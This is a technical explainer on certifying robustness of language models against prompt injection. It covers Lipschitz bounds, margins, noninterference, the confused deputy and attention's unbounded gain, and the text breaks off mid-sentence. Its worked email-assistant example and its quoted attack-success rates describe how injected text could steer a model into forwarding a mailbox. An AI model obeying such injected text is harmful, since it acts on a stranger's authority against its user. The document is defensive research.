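# Bounding how far adversarial input can move a model's internal state: methods, limits and the question of a privilege boundary

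## What is being bounded, and what a privilege boundary requires

A large language model takes text as input and computes a continuation, one short piece at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, which anyone who writes part of the input can change. This influence is usually intended, since a summary should depend on the document. It becomes a security problem when the model can also take actions, such as sending email or running code, because a stranger's web page or message may then steer actions that the stranger has no right to take. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks in which untrusted text makes the model act as if the text were an authorized instruction.

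Several methods put an upper limit on how far a change in a model's input can move its internal state and output. Most came from control theory and research on image classifiers, where the concern was slightly altered images rather than hostile text. If such a limit were small enough and covered everything an untrusted party could write, no wording could trigger a forbidden action, but both conditions are hard to meet.

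### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. This vector is called the token's embedding, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then transforms the embeddings in turn, with each layer producing a new vector at every token's position. These new vectors are the model's hidden states, or activations. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

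Part of each layer works on every position separately. The part that carries information between positions is attention. From the hidden state at each position *j* the layer computes a key vector *k_j* and a value vector *v_j*, and from the hidden state at position *i* it computes a query vector *q_i*. It then assigns position *j* the weight

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over all positions that *i* may attend to. The weights are positive and add up to one. The layer takes the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j, and adds it, after one more matrix multiplication, to the hidden state at *i*.

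If someone changes token 40 of a text, the key and value at position 40 change, which changes the hidden state at position 300. Because the attention weights share a denominator, the change also alters how much weight position 300 gives to every other token. Most language models let a position attend only to itself and earlier positions, but this gives little protection because the model produces its decision after all the text it has to process. Models that accept images turn patches of the picture into vectors of the same kind, and an attacker can adjust pixel values almost continuously instead of choosing from a list of tokens.

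### Measuring a change

A perturbation is the difference between an attacker's input and a reference input, or between the hidden states that the two inputs produce. A norm measures its size. The Euclidean norm, or ordinary length, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5. Some methods instead use the largest entry in absolute value, which is 4 for the same vector. The energy of a perturbation, a term from signal processing, is its squared Euclidean length, summed over tokens if there are several. The energy of (3, 4) is 25.

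The gain of a layer or a whole model, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which it can multiply the length of a perturbation. Formally it is the smallest number *L* for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs *x* and *x′*. It is a worst case. A layer that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has a gain of 2, even though it shrinks any perturbation that lies along the second coordinate. Some methods compute the whole reachable set instead, meaning all the hidden states or outputs that the permitted perturbations can produce, or a simpler shape that is sure to enclose them.

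To get from a change in numbers to a change in behavior one also needs the margin: the difference between the score of the chosen output and that of its nearest competitor. If the scores cannot move far enough to close that gap, the choice stays the same. A certificate is a computed proof of this for a stated set of perturbations, and the certified radius is the largest perturbation size that it covers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a controlled gain, give the basic formula. For Euclidean length, the decision cannot change as long as the perturbation is no longer than

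margin / (√2 · L)

The factor of √2 appears because the gap depends on two scores. The worst perturbation lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by equal amounts, so if the pair of scores moves a Euclidean distance *D*, the gap can shrink by as much as √2 · *D*.

Brau and colleagues also point out that robustness and certifiability are independent. A model may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. Conversely, the distance from an input to a simple linear classifier's decision boundary has an exact formula, but that distance may be tiny.

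### The email assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an incoming email. The assistant also has a tool that can forward the entire mailbox to any address. The user has not asked for that, and policy forbids forwarding on the word of an email's sender. After processing the request and a harmless email, the model scores two options, and "do not forward" beats "forward" by a margin of 2.0. The application acts on whichever score is higher. (A real tool call runs over several tokens, such as the tool's name and the recipient's address, each with a margin of its own. The example folds them into one.)

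The attacker is the sender, who can write anything in the email. Suppose that swapping one token for another moves the embedded input by a distance of 1, though in a real model the distance depends on the two tokens. Swaps at different positions change different coordinates, so their energies add, and *k* swaps have energy *k* and length √*k*.

If the gain from the embedded input to the two scores is 1, the certified radius is 2.0 / 1.41, or about 1.41. This is exactly the length of two swaps, which can at worst make the two scores tie. Three swaps have length 1.73 and fall outside the radius. If the best available bound on the gain is 10, the radius shrinks to 0.14 and the certificate does not cover even one changed word. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too large to rule anything out. Vacuous bounds are easy to produce. The method that takes the least computation multiplies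 the gains of a deep network's layers, and Brau and colleagues note that the product is typically far too pessimistic.

If the attacker rewrites all 400 tokens of an email, the perturbation has length √400 = 20, and the margin holds only if the gain is at most 0.07. A model with a gain that small would have to respond very weakly to its input, which would make it hard to summarize the email.

Even when the radius is large, a certificate establishes only that a decision is stable, and Brau and colleagues stress that a stable decision need not be correct. If the model already wrongly preferred to forward the mailbox on the reference email, the same formula would certify that mistake across the whole neighborhood. The margin also protects the mailbox only if the application always takes the option with the higher score. Many systems instead draw at random, with probabilities that depend on the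 scores. At the standard setting, and with only these two options, a margin of 2.0 leaves "forward" a probability of 1/(1 + e²), about 12%.

### Confused deputies and noninterference

Computer security had a name for the assistant's problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a story he called nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that file, and let it overwrite the billing records.

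The compiler had permission to write to the billing records, but the user did not. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license, and could not keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have one for the billing records.

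Like the compiler, the email assistant holds authority that others could misuse, because it can act on the user's mailbox and reads strangers' words along with the user's. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 and signed by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. He wrote that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". He contrasted this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop that attack permanently with parameterized queries, which pass the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that it is never interpreted as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent separation, because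 it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He expects some risk to remain, so designers need deterministic safeguards outside the model. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, took the same view six months later. He told a London conference audience that models process everything as a single token sequence, with no reliable way to enforce privilege between the system's instructions, the user's query and retrieved content, as reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

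What would it mean to have such a boundary? The classic formal answer is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for any system that takes commands from users and shows them outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of commands, let *p_G(w)* be the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted, and let *out(w, u)* be what user *u* sees after *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with group *G′* if

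out(w, u) = out(p_G(w), u)

for every sequence *w* and every *u* in *G′*. Their example is a file. If the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with some user, and the file did not exist to begin with, then the system will always report to that user that there is no such file, whatever anybody else has done to it.

Goguen and Meseguer separated the policy, which lists who must not affect whom, from the description of the system. Proving security then means proving that the system satisfies the policy. SRI, where they did the work, credits the theory with giving military multilevel security its formal basis. Multilevel security usually aims to keep secrets from flowing down to people without clearance. The definition applies equally well to prompt injection, where the aim is to keep influence from flowing up, from people without authority to decisions that need it.

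Let *D(r, e)* be the assistant's forwarding decision, given the user's request *r* and the email *e*. Noninterference requires that *D(r, e) = D(r, e′)* for every pair of emails *e* and *e′*. This applies only to the privileged decision, meaning an output that carries authority, such as calling a tool, sending data or writing to memory. It doesn't apply to the summary, which has to change with the email.

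A privilege boundary guarantees that untrusted text cannot cause a privileged decision that policy forbids, whatever the text contains. This is slightly more permissive than strict noninterference, which would rule out some legitimate tasks. For example, a user may want the assistant to forward invoices to an accountant, and whether an email is an invoice depends on the email. Where no such exception applies, the two guarantees are equivalent, so the mailbox stays where it is whatever email anyone sends.

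Noninterference requires exact equality, while a bound on hidden states is almost never zero. Such a bound can still establish noninterference for the decision, because the decision is discrete. The email may move the hidden states and shift both scores, but the decision does not change as long as the shift is smaller than the margin. The difficulty is that this must hold for every pair of emails, and impossibility theorems bear on whether any model that makes real use of the text can meet that requirement.

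### Why a low attack rate is not a boundary

Developers of leading models do not publish guarantees of this sort for them. They publish attack success rates, and some of these are now very low. A rate is an average over the attacks that somebody tried, while an attacker needs one success and can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

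1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

In the email example an attempt costs one message, and the thousand messages can go to a thousand different mailboxes.

Anthropic reported the 0.1% figure in the September 2026 system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. In the same test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust of the other developers' models, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the rest. The card also covers adaptive attackers, which refine their attacks against the scenarios used in the test. The table gives those results for Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5, both with extended reasoning on.

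| Test | Attempts allowed | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Computer use, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.68%; 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 |
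| Web browsing, no added safeguards | 10 per scenario | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 |
| Web browsing, strongest safeguards | 10 per scenario | 0%; 0 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

In the computer-use row, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, but they broke two of the 14 scenarios. Treating attempts as independent is only a rough guide, because at 9.26% per attempt, 200 independent tries would break practically every coding scenario, and nine of the 40 were never broken. Some scenarios are much harder to exploit than others, and an attacker who can choose will look for the easy ones. The effect of repeated attempts is clearer in an older model. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 put the success rate on a graphical interface at 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

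The rate for a single model also depends heavily on the attacker. On the same 40 coding scenarios, 2.68% of the first adaptive attacker's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 90.93% of the stronger one's. *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark of office tasks by the outside AI security company PromptArmor, reports a 10.0% attack success rate against the same model with five tries per case, about twice what Gray Swan's attacks achieved in 15. The rates for other models were 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded Fable 5.1 on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), was also at 10.0%.

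Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive, which is somewhat fair because real attackers seldom know the exact setup they are attacking, and repeated failures may expose them. These are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks in practice, but they don't limit what an attack could do.

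If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. The last row of the table covers 1,100 attempts per model, so a perfect score there is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%. The browsing attacks were also developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who tailored them to the newer models might do better.

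### Four tests for any bound

A bound on hidden states would be useful because it covers inputs nobody has tried. Whether a bound amounts to a privilege boundary depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Does the perturbation set contain everything the attacker can write?** A certificate for two swapped tokens does not cover a third, or an inserted paragraph, which shifts the position of all the text after it. The sender of an email chooses every word and also the length.

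2. **Is the bound smaller than the margin of the privileged decision?** In the example, the possible change in the gap between the two scores must stay below 2.0. The margin that counts is the one for forwarding the mailbox. A comfortable average over ordinary outputs is no substitute, and since the margin varies with the user's request, one measurement does not settle it.

3. **Is it deterministic?** Some methods prove that a decision is stable only with high probability, because they estimate it from random samples. A small chance of error may be perfectly acceptable for a noisy photograph. Against someone who can retry, it has to go through the same calculation as the 0.1% above.

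4. **Does it hold for the deployed model?** A proof about a small research network does not carry over to a large commercial one, nor does a proof about a model's original weights automatically cover a compressed copy. Sometimes the deployed system is not even a single model. In the first coding test in the table, a safety filter diverted 95% of the answered requests for Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that older model. A certificate for Fable 5.1 alone would have covered the other 5%.

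## Lipschitz bounds: limiting the gain of each layer

The most direct way to limit how far an input can move a model's scores is to find the gain of each layer and combine the results. This gives a deterministic certificate with almost no computation. Researchers have scaled the method to image classifiers with two billion parameters, but the certified radii remain small.

### The gain of one layer and of a stack

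A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W* and adds a fixed vector. If two inputs differ by *v*, the fixed vector cancels and the outputs differ by *Wv*. The gain is therefore the largest length that *Wv* can have when *v* has length 1. Since ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv, the gain is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, which is also the largest singular value of *W*, or its spectral norm. The gain can exceed every entry of the matrix. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the eigenvalues of WᵀW are 45 and 5, so the gain is √45, or about 6.7. An input change in the direction (1, 1) reaches this gain.

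Between linear layers, a network applies an activation function to each number separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. This can shrink the difference between two numbers but never enlarge it, so ReLU's gain is 1. Earlier papers also gave a gain of 1 for the sigmoid and for softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that add up to one. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrected these values to 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. Bounds that used the old values were valid but looser than necessary.

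If layer *f* has gain *L_f* and the next layer *g* has gain *L_g*, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − x′‖

so the gain of the pair is at most the product of the two gains. Repeating the step gives a bound for any depth. When a layer adds its result to its input, as the layers of language models do, the gains of the two paths add instead. A layer that computes *x + f(x)*, where *f* has gain 1, gets a bound of 2, and fifty such layers get a bound of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

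### From gain to certified radius

The margin formula from the email example follows in three steps. Suppose that option *i* wins by a margin *m*, and that the attacker moves the input by a distance *r*. The vector of scores then moves by some Δ whose length is at most *L · r*. The gap between *i* and any competitor *j* changes by Δ_i − Δ_j, which is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in place *i*, −1 in place *j* and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

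|Δ_i − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L · r

Every other score starts at least *m* below score *i*, so none can exceed it unless *r* is greater than *m* / (√2 · L). *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) proves the same result geometrically. The score vectors in which *i* is highest form a region with one flat boundary for each competing score, and the distance to each boundary is the gap between the two scores divided by √2. The factor √2 depends on the norm. It becomes 2 if changes in both the input and the scores are measured by their largest absolute entry, because both scores can then move by the full amount at once.

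For the email assistant, a gain of 100 instead of 1 shrinks the radius from 1.41 to 0.014, which is too small to cover one swapped token. Covering one at that gain would require a margin of 141. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not help, because it increases the gain and the margin by the same factor.

### Why multiplying gains overstates the total

Take two layers, each with two inputs and two outputs. The first multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1. The next layer does the opposite:

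A = [10, 0; 0, 0.1]  B = [0.1, 0; 0, 10]

Both matrices have a gain of 10, so the product bound is 100. But *BA* is the identity matrix, so its gain is 1. The product bound assumes that the second layer also stretches most the perturbation that the first layer stretches most, but here the second layer shrinks it. In the email example, this overestimate would make the certificate useless, although the model would be no easier to attack. With ten such pairs in a row, the product bound is 10²⁰ and the true gain is still 1.

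Computing the exact gain of a network is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, note, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every network. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced a compromise called LipSDP, which looks at neighboring layers together. Consider a network with one hidden layer, *W₁φ(W₀x)*, where φ applies ReLU or a similar function to each coordinate. Let Δx be the difference between two inputs, Δz = W₀Δx the resulting difference before φ, and Δa the difference after it. The slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, so Δa_i lies between 0 and Δz_i. In algebraic form,

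Δa_i (Δz_i − Δa_i) ≥ 0

for every neuron *i*. LipSDP searches for the smallest number ρ, together with a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each neuron, such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δa‖² ≥ 2 Σ_i λ_i Δa_i (Δz_i − Δa_i)

for all vectors Δx and Δa, including combinations that the network can never produce. In the real network the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side cannot be negative either, which means that the gain is at most √ρ. Finding ρ and the weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem for which standard software finds the global optimum.

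If we put ReLU between the two matrices above and choose weights λ = (0.01, 100) and ρ = 1, the left side minus the right side is (Δx₁ − 0.1Δa₁)² + (Δx₂ − 10Δa₂)². This is never negative, so LipSDP proves that the gain is at most 1. A variant that needs less compute uses a single weight for the whole layer. The best bound it can prove on the same example is about 50, which is better than 100 but still vacuous for the email.

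The original paper also offered a variant meant to be more accurate, with extra weights for pairs of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this variant is wrong. They built a network with two hidden neurons that closely follows the cosine curve. Its gain is about 1, but the variant accepted any gain above zero as an upper bound. The error was to assume that the difference between two neurons obeys the same slope limits as a single neuron, when the two can be on different parts of the activation curve. For example, if the input to one ReLU neuron rises from −1.5 to 0, its output stays the same, while if the input to another rises from 0 to 1, its output also rises by 1. The variants with one weight per neuron or per layer remain valid.

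The main obstacle is network size. In the 2019 experiments, on a nine-core processor, the version with one weight per neuron took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for 3,000. Large language models have tens of thousands of neurons in each such layer. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network of 500 layers and 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes by cutting it into five-layer pieces, but the bounds of the pieces must be multiplied, which brings back some of the looseness. Xue and colleagues later split the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds up the computation for deep networks without losing accuracy. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this family as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

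### Building networks with a gain of 1

A tighter estimate cannot help if the true gain is large, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the gain small. Most work on certified classifiers therefore fixes the gain of every layer at 1 in advance.

The preferred building blocks are orthogonal matrices, the square matrices with WᵀW = I, such as rotations and reflections. They preserve the length of every vector because ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². A matrix whose largest singular value is 1 may still shrink most directions, and over many layers this can erase the differences between classes. A stack of orthogonal matrices has a gain of exactly 1, so the product bound is exact for the linear part of the network. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for obtaining such layers into three groups.

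Training can include a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which pulls each weight matrix W toward orthogonality. The penalty is easy to add, but it competes with the main objective, and the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Small errors compound across layers, so a gain of 1.01 per layer becomes about 2.7 after a hundred layers. A certificate still requires a bound on the gain of the trained network.

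A **parameterization** lets the training algorithm adjust an unrestricted matrix θ, while the network uses a function of θ that is always orthogonal. One such function is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ contains a single free number, and its exponential is a rotation by that number of radians. Training can choose any angle, but the result is always a rotation. The drawback is that every training step has to compute the function and differentiate through it.

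**Optimization along the set of orthogonal matrices.** The matrix *W* starts out orthogonal, and the optimizer keeps it orthogonal at every step. An ordinary gradient step would leave the set of orthogonal matrices, just as a straight line leaves the surface of a globe. The algorithm removes the part of the gradient that points out of the set, then moves along the set in the remaining direction by multiplying *W* by a small rotation.

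The third approach produced the largest networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses only the first few terms of the exponential's power series, which are accurate enough because large models train with small steps. This reduces the extra work per update to at most five matrix multiplications. The omitted terms leave small errors, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the training data.

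The other parts of the network must also have a gain of at most 1. LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. To carry information between neighboring parts of an image, LipNeXt shifts some of the features by one position. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution, the usual operation for this purpose, preserves length only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt has no attention layers, because standard attention has no comparable limit on its gain.

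### Why training must also enlarge margins

A network with a gain of 1 can have certified radii that are correct but all close to zero, because the radius also depends on the margin. A large margin alone doesn't guarantee robustness either. Brau and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary network classified a small photograph with a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. On the same photograph, a network with a gain of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

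Once the gain is fixed, training can target a particular radius ε. A decision is certified at ε if its margin exceeds √2 · L · ε, so a simple training objective penalizes each example by any shortfall in its margin. For the email assistant with a gain of 1, certifying against one swapped token requires a margin above about 1.41. Another method, GloRo, adds an "abstain" option whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε. If the original answer still scores highest, it is certified, so ordinary training methods can reward certification directly.

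Margins cannot grow without limit. If a network gives different answers for two inputs a distance *D* apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than *D*, since otherwise the network would have to give two answers for some input between them. Training for larger radii therefore tends to reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs, as LipNeXt's results on ImageNet clearly show.

### Certified accuracy on images

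Certified accuracy, the standard measure, is the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without any perturbation. The table gives the best LipNeXt results, which are the highest published for networks with a gain of 1. Distances are Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The two CIFAR rows come from a model trained with additional computer-generated images.

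| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), trained for small radius | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
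| ImageNet (1,000 classes), trained for large radius | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

These radii are small. An attacker reaches the first, 0.14 (36/255), by changing one color value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius allows a change of about two-thirds of a step in each. Turning a single black pixel white is a perturbation of length √3, or 1.73, which exceeds even the largest radius in the table. Certificates of this size cover invisible noise. They don't constrain an attacker who can replace part of the picture, and the sender of an email has that kind of control over a model's input.

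Larger networks have improved certified accuracy, but not dramatically. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the previous best network of this type had 51 million parameters and a certified accuracy of 14.2%. At radius 0.14, an earlier network with 86 million parameters and extra generated images reached 40.7%, half a point below LipNeXt, which used more than twenty times as many parameters but no extra images. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at radius 0.14 and 1.3 points at radius 1.0. More data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which certified accuracy rose by about 5% each time the training set doubled.

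Other kinds of certificate can do better. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14 for randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. But that guarantee is probabilistic and took 2,000 runs of the model per image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reports certified accuracy at or near the best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its method puts a simple classifier with an exact radius formula on top of a pretrained network and bounds the network's gain only locally.

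### What can still go wrong with a valid formula

A certified decision is stable but not necessarily correct. In the smoothing experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, 70.1% of the images were certified, but only 56.1% were both certified and classified correctly, so about a fifth of the certified images were misclassified. These mistakes can be identified because test images are labelled, whereas incoming emails have no labels to check against.

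The program that computes the certificate may also be faulty. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the gain look too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach from above instead. They also describe an audit of GloRo's published code that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if that figure were correct.

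The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round every result. Rounding makes a network's output change in tiny jumps, and an arbitrarily small change in input can trigger one, so the program that runs has no finite gain. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) keeps the gain of the idealized network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs for any permitted perturbation. He evaluates dense networks, in which every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, rather than architectures such as LipNeXt. Because LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format, Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of its gain depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

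## Why attention has no useful Lipschitz bound so far

LipNeXt reached two billion parameters without attention layers, but language models depend on them. The standard attention layer has no finite gain. Normalizing its inputs makes the gain finite, but the provable limit is still very large. General-purpose language models constrained to a small gain have so far lost much of their accuracy.

### How the other tokens set the gain

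Attention uses weights that depend on its input, whereas a linear layer's weights are fixed. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that, because of this dependence, there is no upper limit on how much attention can amplify a change in its input.

A two-token example shows why attention has no useful Lipschitz bound so far. Each token is a single number, which is also its query, key and value. The earlier token is 10 and the later one is 0. The later token's query is 0, so both of its scores are 0, both tokens get a weight of 1/2, and the output at the later position is 5. If the later token rises to 0.1, its score with the earlier token becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and its score with itself 0.01. The weight on the earlier token rises to 0.73 and the output to 7.3. An input change of 0.1 has moved the output by 2.3, which is 23 times as much.

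If the earlier token is 100 and the nudge is 0.01, the output goes from 50 to about 73, an amplification of 2,300. In general, when the earlier token is *s* and the later one is 0, the derivative of the output with respect to the later token is

1/2 + s²/4

The second term is the variance of the two tokens, which grows without limit as they move apart, and so does the gain. Kim and colleagues proved the same for vectors of any length and for layers with several attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism). They also showed that adding constant terms to the queries and keys does not bound the gain.

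The multiplications before and after the softmax prevent a useful bound. In the example, the score multiplies the nudge by 10, and the value then multiplies the resulting change in weight by another 10. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the softmax itself has a Lipschitz bound of 1/2 across a family of norms, including both used here, so it is not the cause.

### Confining the inputs to a ball

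In most language models, a normalization layer rescales every hidden state before attention uses it. A common version, RMSNorm, scales a vector with *d* entries to length √*d*, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If those factors are all 1 and each vector has 4,096 entries, every vector leaves the layer with length 64. Attention therefore receives only vectors inside a ball of some radius *R*, and its gain on that bounded region is finite.

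Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large the gain can be inside such a ball. For a text of *n* tokens it is at most *C*√*n*, where *C* depends on the layer's weights and on *R*. Another bound does not depend on the length of the text at all, but has the form

C R² exp(C R²)

with a different constant *C*. For *R* = 64, even a *C* of only 0.01 makes the exponential factor about 6 × 10¹⁷. A better proof could not remove this growth, because Castin and colleagues found inputs whose gain also grows exponentially in *R*², with a constant at most 16 times smaller.

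A better bound holds for very large *R* when the number of tokens is fixed. The constant in *C*√*n* then stops depending on the radius, except on a set of inputs that has zero probability of being chosen at random. The two-token example must be in this set, since its gain keeps growing with *s*. A certificate must cover these inputs too, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

Similar bounds hold when each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. Castin and colleagues also measured the gain of attention layers in two older models, BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text, the gain grew roughly as the fourth root of the length, so it was about 3.2 times larger for a text 100 times longer. On inputs built to be sensitive, it grew as the square root, so the same increase in length made it 10 times larger. They built those inputs directly as vectors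 fed to the layer, so there may be no text that produces them. Each measurement also gives the gain at a single input, while a certificate requires the largest gain anywhere in the neighborhood.

Normalization can also greatly amplify small changes. RMSNorm multiplies a small change perpendicular to *x* by √*d* / ‖*x*‖. For a hidden state with *d* = 4,096 entries, this factor is 0.1 if the state has length 640 but 100 if it has length 0.64, and it grows without limit as the length approaches zero. LayerNorm, an older version that also subtracts the mean, has the same problem when a token's entries are nearly equal, as Brau and colleagues note. Programmers usually add a small constant under the square root in the denominator. A constant of 10⁻⁵ caps the factor at about 316, but a model with 32 layers has about 64 normalization steps, and multiplying their caps gives 10¹⁶⁰.

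Real hidden states are seldom that short. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports that the average length of hidden states grew with depth in the models measured, so normalization may well shrink most perturbations. But using this in a certificate would require proving that no permitted input can produce a very short hidden state.

### Attention layers with a known gain

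Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with a squared distance, so that the weight on token *j* is proportional to

exp(−‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d)

where *d* is again the length of the query vector. Queries and keys must come from the same matrix, since with separate matrices the gain can still be unbounded. In the two-token example, a token at 0 now gives a token at 10 a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, and a small nudge hardly changes that. Wherever the other token lies, the derivative at zero stays below about 1.31. For longer texts the proven bound still increases with the number of tokens *N*, roughly as √*N* · log *N*. With 400 tokens, a single 64-dimensional head and weight matrices of gain 1, their formula gives about 39 for one layer.

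The image model *LipsFormer* (2023) uses cosine similarity instead. It scales queries and keys to a fixed length before multiplying them, so the scores depend only on the angle between them and cannot exceed a set value. LipsFormer also replaces LayerNorm with a step that centers the entries without dividing by their spread, and multiplies each layer's contribution by a small weight before adding it to the hidden state. But computing the cosine requires dividing by a length, so the bound again needs a small constant in the denominator. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that the official LipsFormer code sets this constant to zero, which may make any bound impossible.

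It is also possible to build an attention layer with a gain of exactly 1, in a limited sense. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use a layer that changes a token *x* to

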